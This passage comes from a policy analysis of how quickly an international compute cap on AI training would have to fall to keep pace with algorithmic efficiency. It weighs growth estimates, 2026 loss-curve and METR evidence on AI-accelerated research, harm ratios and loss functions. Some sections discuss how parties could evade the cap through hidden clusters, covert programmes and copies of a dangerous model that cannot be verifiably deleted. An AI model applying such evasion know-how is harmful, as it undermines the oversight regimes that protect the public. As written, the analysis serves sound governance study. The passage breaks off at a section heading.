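If a model already has the capability, later developers can match it with less training compute by copying published methods, training on the existing model's outputs (distillation), or letting the new model compute for longer on each question. This makes a cap that counts only the new model's training compute less restrictive. An estimate that excludes distilled models may be right for studying scientific progress, but it omits some of the savings the cap has to offset.

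Developers would probably spend the first years of an agreement in this position. The proposed caps start at 10^24 FLOP, well below what leading developers use now. If a model that took 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reproduce it. That would take about four years if efficiency improved 3× a year, two years at 10×, and just over one year at 60×.

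However, developers have no finished model to imitate when they pursue a capability that no model has, such as the superintelligence that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. Ho points out that if the largest existing model used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce its abilities but does not let anyone train a more capable model with the same 10^25 FLOP. The slower frontier rate is a better guide to progress beyond existing models. But capped developers would first have to regain the level of existing models, and they could do that at the catch-up rate.

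The catch-up rate also includes a one-time gain from removing waste. Suppose a developer used 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability but wasted four-fifths of it, so 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have been enough. Drafters who relied on the observed figure would set the starting level too high, and a lower initial cap would fix that. Lowering the cap by an extra factor of five every year would be an overreaction, because developers can remove that waste only once. This is a reason not to extend 60× a year over a long schedule, even if it accurately describes how fast some models lost their lead.

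Scale dependence may also make a falling cap easier to maintain than past rates suggest. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6× for every tenfold increase in compute. If a new invention behaved the same way and saved 10× at 10^24 FLOP, it would save only about 1.5× at 10^22 FLOP. A schedule that allowed for the full 10× would then be nearly seven times tighter than necessary when the cap reached 10^22 FLOP.

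Counting on this would be risky. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller inventions they studied helped about equally at every scale, and nobody has measured how gains from better data or post-training change between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. Developers under a cap would also have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, whereas at present they can choose methods that help only in large ones.

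These points suggest a rate above the 2024 study's 3× a year and, for a schedule lasting several years, below 60×. The most relevant estimates are 9× for models that use compute best and a median of 16× for catch-up progress, with Ho's 10× between them. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems because all three draw on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

### Whether past rates will continue

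All these estimates describe the past, and the pace has probably changed at least once already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting that October. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a similar break in the same kind of data, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. However, its method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so the 2024 break is likely but not certain.

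New evidence appeared in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 as part of an argument for limits on loss. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

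Pachocki plotted loss against date, so the sevenfold acceleration in loss could reflect larger training runs as well as better efficiency. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot against training FLOP, without which outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, plausibly attributes a good deal of it to compute, and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded while applying two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI clearing a backlog, and the curve should flatten again.

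The flat part is also a poor guide to efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, mostly through post-training. Mowshowitz also reports two possible sources of error: OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and it may not have corrected for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Other measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR researchers' tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

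Anthropic's response is more informative about efficiency because it covers compute as well as loss. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The same report describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and a clear jump in capability. Kaplan gives no annual rate, so his statement cannot replace the estimates above. But if McCandlish is right that outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, they have also underestimated its models' efficiency.

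AI may be causing some of the recent acceleration by helping with the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most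 of the evidence METR found most informative.

If capability grows twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must grow much more than twice as fast, measured in orders of magnitude a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the rise in frontier capability at about 0.55 points a year, of which better algorithms and data contributed about 0.30. If the total were 1.4× as large and compute still contributed 0.25, the annual efficiency factor would rise from 6× to about 22×. If the total were 1.9× as large, the factor would be about 110×. Both results are rough illustrations rather than estimates, because they assume that the k of older LLaMA models applies to current ones. They show that even modestly faster capability growth could bring efficiency growth to the fast end of the published intervals.

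The acceleration could also build on itself, as better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress kept compounding, a cap that fell at any constant rate would eventually be falling too slowly to offset it. Ho is more sceptical and expects limited compute to hold back even automated researchers, but would still put the chance of progress as fast as five orders of magnitude in a year at around 15% if AI research were automated. Whitfill and colleagues treat better algorithms as partly a product of investment in compute, so a cap might also slow the progress it has to offset.

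### The estimates together, and a working distribution

The table converts each estimate to an annual efficiency factor and a halving time. The intervals are not directly comparable, because some are 80%, 90% or 95% intervals and others are the range of results from different methods or groups of models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual efficiency factor | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
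| Ho and colleagues (2024), pooled | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, mostly pretraining | 3× (2× to 40×) | 7.6 (2.3 to 12) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.23× | 10.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Benchmark scores | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 (2.1 to no halving) |
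| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | Benchmark scores | 9× (3× to 40×) | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Benchmark scores | 10× (2× to 400×) | 3.6 (1.4 to 12) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | One benchmark (MMLU) | 2× to 5× | 5.2 to 12 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 16× | 2.9 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up progress, 2023 to 2025 | 60× | 2.0 |
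| Scher, forecast | Catch-up progress over the next year | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.8 (1.6 to 12) |
| Ho (2026), best guess | All training compute | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) |

Comparing schedules requires a probability for each possible rate of efficiency growth, and the most convenient source is Ho's best guess, an 80% interval from 2× to 50× a year. In orders of magnitude a year, that interval runs from 0.30 to 1.70, so its centre is 1.0, or 10×. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, and the interval extends 0.70 on each side. The working distribution is therefore normal in orders of magnitude a year, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.55.

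Under this distribution, there is an 84% chance that efficiency grows too fast for a cap that halves every eight months to offset, and about an 8% chance that it grows faster than 60× a year. The distribution also includes a 3 or 4% chance that efficiency gets worse, which is unrealistic but too small to matter much.

The fast end of the distribution is a more serious weakness. A normal distribution with these values makes a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year practically impossible, whereas Ho gives it a chance of around 15% if AI research is automated. The distribution therefore suits a world in which people still do most of the research. Ho's guess also predates the loss curves and METR's assessment, so its centre of 10× a year may now be too low.

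## The costs of cutting too slowly and of cutting too fast

If efficiency growth is as likely to be above 10× a year as below it, a schedule that lowers the cap 10× a year will fall behind about half the time. How much that matters depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The argument for a faster schedule has four steps:

1. A cap that falls too slowly eventually permits a dangerous model.
2. A dangerous model would do far more harm than the loss of some of AI's benefits.
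3. Nobody can undo the creation of such a model, whereas the parties can raise a cap that is too low.
4. The schedule should therefore err towards speed.

Scher and colleagues suggest a conservative starting limit because nobody knows how much training compute produces a particularly dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Applying the same reasoning to the rate at which the cap falls requires some idea of the harm ratio, which is the harm from a cap one order of magnitude too loose divided by the harm from a cap one order of magnitude too tight.

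### Whether a slow decline leads to a dangerous model

The starting buffer is the gap between the first cap and the compute needed to train a dangerous model on the start date. If efficiency grows faster than the cap falls, this buffer eventually runs out, but that may take a long time. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and halves every eight months, and a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP at the start. Developers could legally train that model after 18 months if efficiency grows 60× a year, after 3.6 years at 10×, and after 78 years at 3×. Drafters who are confident in 3× have little reason to cut faster.

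The buffer may be smaller than it looks, because Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that speeds up AI research probably takes less compute to train than one that can directly cause a catastrophe. Barnett adds that governments may discover the threshold for dangerous models only after passing it.

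A more serious objection is that a fast schedule only postpones the problem. Once a dangerous model takes less compute than the floor of about 10^22 FLOP, a lower cap cannot stop it. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start reaches the floor after four years. The eight-month schedule would have permitted it after 3.6 years, so even an ideal schedule gains only about four months. If the model took 10^25 FLOP at the start, the eight-month schedule would permit it after 1.8 years and it would reach the floor after 3 years. The possible gain is then 14 months, so speed matters most when the buffer is small.

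These figures probably understate the gain, because a hidden cluster is a poor substitute for a leading company training legally. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. The parties could also use the extra months to find hidden chips or enforce limits on research. The first premise is therefore sound if "eventually" means within the life of the agreement, and whether it does depends on the buffer and the true rate of efficiency growth.

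### What a tighter cap gives up

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these estimates concern advanced AI in general, and the chance that a model just above the intended cap causes a catastrophe could be much lower.

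The benefits at stake could also be very large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so a one-year delay could mean some 60 million deaths that such medicine might have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

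But most of these losses come from having a cap at all, so a slower rate would not avoid them. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, and Barnett would allow some training for narrow, safe purposes. The loss from cutting too fast is the value of the additional models that a correctly set cap would have allowed, which might include a medical or scientific model that needs 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the cap has already fallen to 10^23.

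Enforcement also becomes more intrusive as the cap falls. If inspectors monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, then to keep evasion equally slow they would have to monitor clusters of more than 1.6 H100s under a cap of 10^23, and even a fraction of a single chip under a cap of 10^22. That means inspecting universities and small businesses as well as large data centres. Bostrom worries that the control apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some authoritarian risk but expect less of it than on the current path.

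A lower cap also makes cheating more rewarding. To get a hundredfold advantage in compute, a cheater needs 10^26 FLOP if honest developers can use 10^24, but only 10^24 if they can use 10^22. The smaller run takes a hundredth of the hardware and is much easier to hide. Bostrom warns that some parties to a pause may cheat through covert programmes, that work may move to less cooperative states, and that national security exemptions could shift it towards the military. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless, making people less willing to accept one when they need it.

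### Unused algorithmic progress

When a compute cap falls, developers have to use some or all of the gain from better algorithms to stay under the cap. The unused potential of those algorithms is called an overhang. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same problem with limits on pretraining loss. Someone may leak or steal the unused methods, and if the limit is relaxed or a company breaks it, capabilities could catch up very quickly.

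A faster schedule makes the eventual jump in compute larger. After two years, a cap that halves every eight months has fallen 8×, while one that falls 10× a year has fallen 100×. If the parties then restored the original limit, developers could immediately use 8 or 100 times as much compute. If efficiency had grown at the same rate in both cases, they would end up with equally capable models. But the faster schedule takes away experience with the models in between, which Bostrom thinks would help the world adapt.

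Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained by the delay. They add that the limits might last or the parties might lift them gradually, and that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. This is a good answer for an agreement that ends in an orderly way, but gradual lifting does not help if a party steals the methods or leaves the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favour of a limit that also restricted the build-up of unused progress.

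### Which mistakes are irreversible

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and gains from running models for longer; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of autonomous AI |
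| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

A lower cap can help prevent the development, and so the release, of a dangerous model. It does little to prevent algorithmic progress or new paradigms, which Barnett also considers almost impossible to reverse.

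Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the earlier situation, because its developer could not prove to other states that no copy remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, small enough to copy easily. Ordinary training also puts many copies on different chips and saves intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs would not rule out secret extraction from the hardware, and the developer is better placed than any outsider to attempt it.

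Governments would then have to control the model's use, which is much harder than controlling its training because a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. A single mistake in the schedule could therefore leave the parties with a permanent monitoring problem.

Bostrom favours nearly the opposite order, building highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. If Barnett is right about deletion, though, a pause at that stage depends on every state trusting the developer to keep the model secure and unused. Such a pause might work for a company with a short lead, but rival governments would find it much harder to accept.

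The parties can legally raise a cap at any time, but they may find this difficult in practice. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would let an international agency lower its compute limit to offset better algorithms, but raise it only if that is safe, and suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard. Such a rule makes sense if a loose cap is the greater danger, but it could also keep a cap that has fallen too far in place for years. Bostrom sees a particular risk that a strictly enforced global ban becomes permanent, since at every review the people in charge may have a reason to wait a little longer. Raising the cap later would also not help people who had already died waiting for a treatment.

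### Option value and sunk costs

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people should be more cautious about irreversible decisions when they expect to have better information later. Keeping a choice open has a value of its own, called option value, because the decision-maker can use that information.

Suppose an agreement lasts two years and a tight cap loses one unit of benefits a year. There is a 10% chance that a loose cap would immediately lead to a disaster that loses 15 units, and after one year researchers will know whether it would. If the parties had to choose one cap for both years, they would choose the loose one, since its expected loss is 1.5 units and the tight cap's is 2. But they could start with the tight cap and loosen it after a year if the research shows that this is safe. They would then lose 1 unit in the first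 year and an expected 0.1 in the second, or 1.1 in total. If they started with the loose cap, the research would come too late to prevent a disaster.

This advantage depends on learning something during the first year. A tight cap might slow that learning by depriving researchers of new systems to study, although they could still study existing models, many of which were trained with far more compute than the cap would allow.

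Irreversible costs can also favour waiting. In climate policy, Kolstad (1996) shows in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* that a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, but may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money cannot be recovered. In the example above, if imposing the tight cap also had an unrecoverable cost of 0.5 units, starting tight would cost 1.6 units and the loose cap would again be better.

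An AI agreement has sunk costs, such as data centres that companies built expecting continued progress. Most of them arise when the agreement begins, so they matter more to the decision to sign it than to how fast the cap should fall. They are also small compared with extinction. A sunk cost that led to catastrophe would be an exception, which is why the possible collapse of the agreement matters so much.

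### Whether a collapsed agreement is reversible

If a falling cap drives a major power out of the agreement, raising the cap may not bring it back. Barnett rates a refusal to accept verification as reversible, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But Barnett also lists such a refusal as a possible direct cause of the development of a dangerous model, so the collapse of the agreement is reversible only until someone trains such a model.

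That might not take long. The chips would still be in their data centres, running existing models, and the leading companies would have several years of algorithmic improvements to use on those chips. Worse relations between the powers, which Barnett considers difficult to reverse, could also keep them from negotiating again in time.

This weakens the third premise considerably. The parties can correct a cap that is somewhat too tight, but one so tight that it destroys the agreement could cause the same permanent loss as one that is too loose. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible" but does not say how likely they are.

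A slow schedule can also cause an agreement to collapse. Governments have little reason to accept inspections and lost revenue for a cap that no longer limits anything, and a serious accident under a loose cap would discredit the agreement. The risk of collapse is therefore an argument against both very slow and very fast cuts. Even if the first three premises hold, they only support cutting somewhat faster than the central estimate, and how much faster depends on the harm ratio.

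### Attempts to put numbers on the trade-off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a choice between economic growth and extinction. AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. In this model, it is worth continuing as long as

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Society should continue if the annual risk is 1%, because the right-hand side is then 10, which is more than six, but should stop at once if the risk is 2%, because the right-hand side falls to 5. Both risks are within the range of reasonable opinion.

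How long society should continue at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number, γ. With γ = 1, society should continue for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, people have less to gain from further wealth, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk reaches 4%.

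Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in return for AI's benefits. Bostrom makes a similar calculation using only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left, so developing it would raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97%.

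The last column of the table shows how many times worse extinction is than forgoing AI's benefits, as implied by each acceptable risk. It is the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. "Unlimited growth" is a scenario in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Ratio of stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, γ close to 1 | 35% | 1.9 |
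| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 52 |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 3, AI halves the death rate | 26.5% | 2.8 |
| Jones: unlimited growth, γ = 3, low discounting | 0.9% | 110 |
| Jones: unlimited growth, γ = 3, low discounting, AI halves the death rate | 91% | 0.1 |
| Bostrom: 20 extra years of life | 33% | 2 |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life | 97% | 0.03 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 3,000. Much of the variation depends on whether AI makes people live longer. Extra years of life directly offset the risk of death and keep their value, while extra wealth matters less the richer people already are.

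Discounting, which means giving less weight to the future, can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones finds that when AI brings only wealth, discounting less lowers the acceptable risk because it makes extinction a greater loss. When AI also halves the death rate, he finds that discounting less raises the acceptable risk, because more of the benefit lies in the future. In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, raising the discount rate from zero to 3% changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

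The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. Counting future generations usually lengthens it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays could be justified when they reduce existential risk. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that concern for existing people alone is not the view he would endorse all things considered.

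However, concern for people alive today can be enough to justify caution. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's 2025 paper supports this by modeling a 1% extinction risk that spending could halve. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years if only people alive today count, and 29.5% with a modest weight on future people. But when Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

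### From the stakes to a harm ratio

These models mostly compare having advanced AI with not having it, or launching it at different dates. A harm ratio concerns a much smaller choice. A cap one order of magnitude too loose raises the chance of catastrophe but does not make it certain. If efficiency grows 10× a year, a cap one order of magnitude too tight sets developers back about a year, without a permanent loss of AI's benefits.

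Under Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence with a 97% risk of catastrophe is better than giving it up forever, but waiting a year is better than launching now if the delay reduces the risk from 20% to 18%. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before superintelligence. If a launch has an 80% chance of success, waiting a year is therefore about as bad as adding 1.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, slightly less than the 2 points the delay removes.

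Suppose a cap one order of magnitude too tight delays all the benefits of superintelligence by a year. If a cap one order of magnitude too loose adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the harm ratio is about 5. If it adds only one point, the ratio is about 0.5, and the schedule should err towards cutting the cap too slowly.

The ratio is much higher if the delay costs only money. Jones's 2025 paper uses a standard value of $10 million per life, so avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If a cap that is too tight costs 1% of GDP for one year, or about $850 per person, and a cap that is too loose adds one percentage point of risk, the ratio is about 120.

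The monetary comparison is probably closer to the choice drafters face. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the timing of superintelligence depends on when the parties consider it safe, so a slightly lower cap need not delay it by a year. A tighter cap would mainly deprive the parties of some useful but less powerful models. The delay matters more if a low cap slows safety research or if raising it proves politically impossible.

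The ratio also depends on how far the cap is below the danger level. While that buffer is larger than one order of magnitude, a cap that is one order too loose does not yet permit a dangerous model, so the immediate harm may be close to zero. Near the danger level, the same error could be disastrous.

Finally, the risk that the agreement collapses limits the harm ratio, however much weight extinction receives. Suppose a cap one order of magnitude too loose adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while a cap one order of magnitude too tight adds 2 points by making the agreement more likely to fail. Both errors increase the risk of the same catastrophe, so giving it more weight cannot raise the ratio above 5. Drafters who want to justify a very high ratio therefore have to show that the parties would stay in the agreement as the cap fell.

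## Turning unequal costs into a decline rate

Barnett recommends a conservative approach to restraining AI because governments may not recognise a point of no return. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the problem to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". Neither quantifies how conservative to be, either as a harm ratio or as an acceptable probability of error.

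A loss function can turn this advice into a rate. It assigns a loss to every possible error, and the best decline rate has the lowest expected loss across the possible rates of efficiency growth. Here the error is drift, g − d, where g is true efficiency growth and d is the decline rate, both in orders of magnitude a year. Positive drift means the cap is falling too slowly.

The calculations below use the working distribution, which is normal with mean μ = 1.0 (10× a year) and standard deviation σ = 0.545 before rounding.

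### Costs proportional to the error

In the simplest case, each order of magnitude of positive drift causes a units of harm, and each order of magnitude of negative drift causes b units. The harm ratio is a ÷ b.

This is a reasonable reading of the fog analogy. If the danger level is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within a range of several, each order of magnitude by which the cap is too loose adds the same probability of passing the danger level.

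To find the best rate, suppose the parties raise d very slightly. If the cap was falling too slowly, they save a for each unit of the change. If it was already falling fast enough, they lose b. Let F(d) be the probability that efficiency growth is below d. At the best rate, the expected saving equals the expected loss:

a × (1 − F(d)) = b × F(d)

F(d) = a ÷ (a + b)

The best rate is therefore the a ÷ (a + b) quantile of the distribution, which is the value that efficiency growth stays below with that probability. With a harm ratio of 4, for example, a ÷ (a + b) is 4/5, so the cap should fall fast enough to keep up with efficiency in 80% of cases. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive this rule for economic forecasts and note that it does not require a normal distribution. For any distribution, one can read the rate off the cumulative curve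 at a ÷ (a + b). *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) mentions a similar problem, in which electricity companies decide how much reserve capacity to hold.

For the working distribution, the best rate is μ + zσ, where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. At a harm ratio of 10, z is 1.335, so the best rate is 1 + 1.335 × 0.545 = 1.73 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 53. The table includes the harm ratios of roughly 0.5, 5 and 120 from the earlier examples.

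| Harm ratio | Chance that the cap keeps up | Decline rate per year | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.8× | 31 months |
| 1 | 50% | 10× | 24 months |
| 4 | 80% | 29× | 16 months |
| 5 | 83% | 34× | 16 months |
| 10 | 91% | 53× | 14 months |
| 100 | 99% | 186× | 11 months |
| 120 | 99.2% | 202× | 10 months |

The best decline rate rises slowly with the harm ratio. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 more than triples the annual factor, but the cap reaches the floor only about three months sooner. The choice between 10 and 100 therefore matters mostly in the agreement's first year.

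The rule also works for lopsided distributions, which matters because an agreement might restrict research. Under MIRI's proposal, monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. Suppose such restrictions have a 50% chance of stopping efficiency growth completely, and the working distribution applies otherwise. At a harm ratio of 1, the cap should then stay constant. At a harm ratio of 10, it should still fall 31× a year. If falling behind is harmful enough, the cap should fall quickly even when a ban has a good chance of succeeding.

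### Costs that rise exponentially on the slow side

Under linear costs, the second order of magnitude of drift does no more harm than the first. It might do much more if the first uses up most of the distance to the danger level. The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for problems of this kind in the 1970s, in work on property valuation. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, uses it to show that a rational forecaster can be wrong in the same direction on average. It has the name "linex" because it is roughly linear on one side of zero and roughly exponential on the other:

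cost = s × (e^(cx) − cx − 1)

Here x is drift, s sets the scale and c sets the asymmetry. When c is positive, the cost rises almost exponentially if the cap falls too slowly and almost linearly if it falls too fast.

The best rate follows in three steps. If efficiency growth is normal, the expected value of e^(c(g − d)) is e^(c(μ − d) + c²σ²/2). The expected cost is therefore

s × (e^(c(μ − d) + c²σ²/2) − c(μ − d) − 1)

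Setting its derivative with respect to d equal to zero requires the exponential term to equal 1, so its exponent must be zero:

c(μ − d) + c²σ²/2 = 0

d = μ + cσ²/2

The best rate is the mean plus half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. Unlike the quantile rule, this formula depends on the distribution being normal.

One can compare the two loss functions by choosing c to set the ratio of the loss from one order of magnitude of positive drift to the loss from one order of magnitude of negative drift. A ratio of 10 requires c = 3.33, which gives a decline rate of 1 + 3.33 × 0.297 ÷ 2 = 1.49 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 31.

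| Harm ratio at one order of magnitude | Linear costs | Linex costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 10× |
| 4 | 29× | 20× |
| 10 | 53× | 31× |
| 100 | 186× | 86× |

The exponential loss function leads to slower cuts because it is almost symmetric for small errors, and most errors under the working distribution are small. With c = 3.33, the loss from a cap that falls too slowly is only about 3 times the loss from one that falls too fast when the error is half an order of magnitude, but 137 times when the error is two orders of magnitude.

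With enough uncertainty, the order reverses and linex costs require a faster decline than linear costs. The safety margin is proportional to the standard deviation under linear costs and to the variance under linex costs, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the first margin and quadruples the second. At a harm ratio of 10, the reversal happens at a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the standard deviation were twice its present value, the cap would have to fall by a factor of about 285 a year under linear costs and about 950 under linex costs.

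A margin can also become too large when uncertainty falls. Christoffersen and Diebold show that under linex loss, a fixed allowance based on average uncertainty can be worse than no allowance when uncertainty is low. In this example, keeping the old margin would be worse than matching the central estimate if better data reduced the standard deviation below about 0.36 (an 80% interval of roughly 3.5× to 29× a year).

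### Harm proportional to the effective cap

Third, harm might rise in proportion to the effective cap, so a cap 100× too loose would be ten times as harmful as one 10× too loose. The parties might then try to keep the expected effective cap at its starting level. To do this, they would have to lower the cap faster than the central estimate implies, because unexpectedly fast efficiency growth raises the average more than unexpectedly slow growth lowers it.

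Suppose efficiency is equally likely to grow by 4× or 25× a year, with a central estimate of 10× on a logarithmic scale. After one year, the average gain is 14.5×. After two years, the gain is either 16× or 625×, an average of about 320×, so the cap must fall by 17.9× a year to offset it. After three years, the average gain is about 7,800×, and the required rate is 19.9× a year. As the horizon grows, the required rate approaches the faster rate, 25× a year.

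For a normal distribution, the calculation is easiest in natural logarithms. One order of magnitude is 2.303 natural-log units, so the working distribution has a mean of 2.303 and a variance of 1.575. After T years, the expected effective cap relative to the starting cap is

e^((mean − d) × T + variance × T²/2)

Setting this equal to 1 gives

d = mean + variance × T/2

This is the linex result again, with an asymmetry parameter that grows in proportion to the horizon. For a one-year horizon, d is 2.303 + 0.787 = 3.09, so the cap falls by a factor of 22 a year. The annual factor rises to 48 for a two-year horizon and 106 for a three-year horizon.

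The horizon effect arises because the formula assumes that efficiency growth has one unknown value for the whole period, so an error in the rate compounds. If each year's growth were an independent draw from the same distribution, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and 22× a year would be enough over any horizon. The formula's assumption is probably closer to the truth, since most of the uncertainty is about the underlying trend rather than variation from year to year.

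Even so, 106× a year is hard to defend. There is only a 3% chance that efficiency grows faster than that. If it grew at the central rate of 10×, the effective cap after three years would be about 1,200 times tighter than intended. The expected value stays at the starting level only because a few extreme cases offset all the others. Half of the expected value comes from cases in which efficiency grows more than about 1,100× a year. The working distribution gives these cases a probability of around 1 in 12,000, but nobody has evidence about probabilities that small.

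The assumption that harm grows tenfold with each tenfold loosening of the cap also fails in those cases, because once the cap permits a model that could kill everyone, loosening it further adds little harm. Proportional harm is more plausible for a cap that stays close to its intended level, so the one-year result of 22× deserves more attention than the three-year result of 106×.

### How the width of the interval changes the rate

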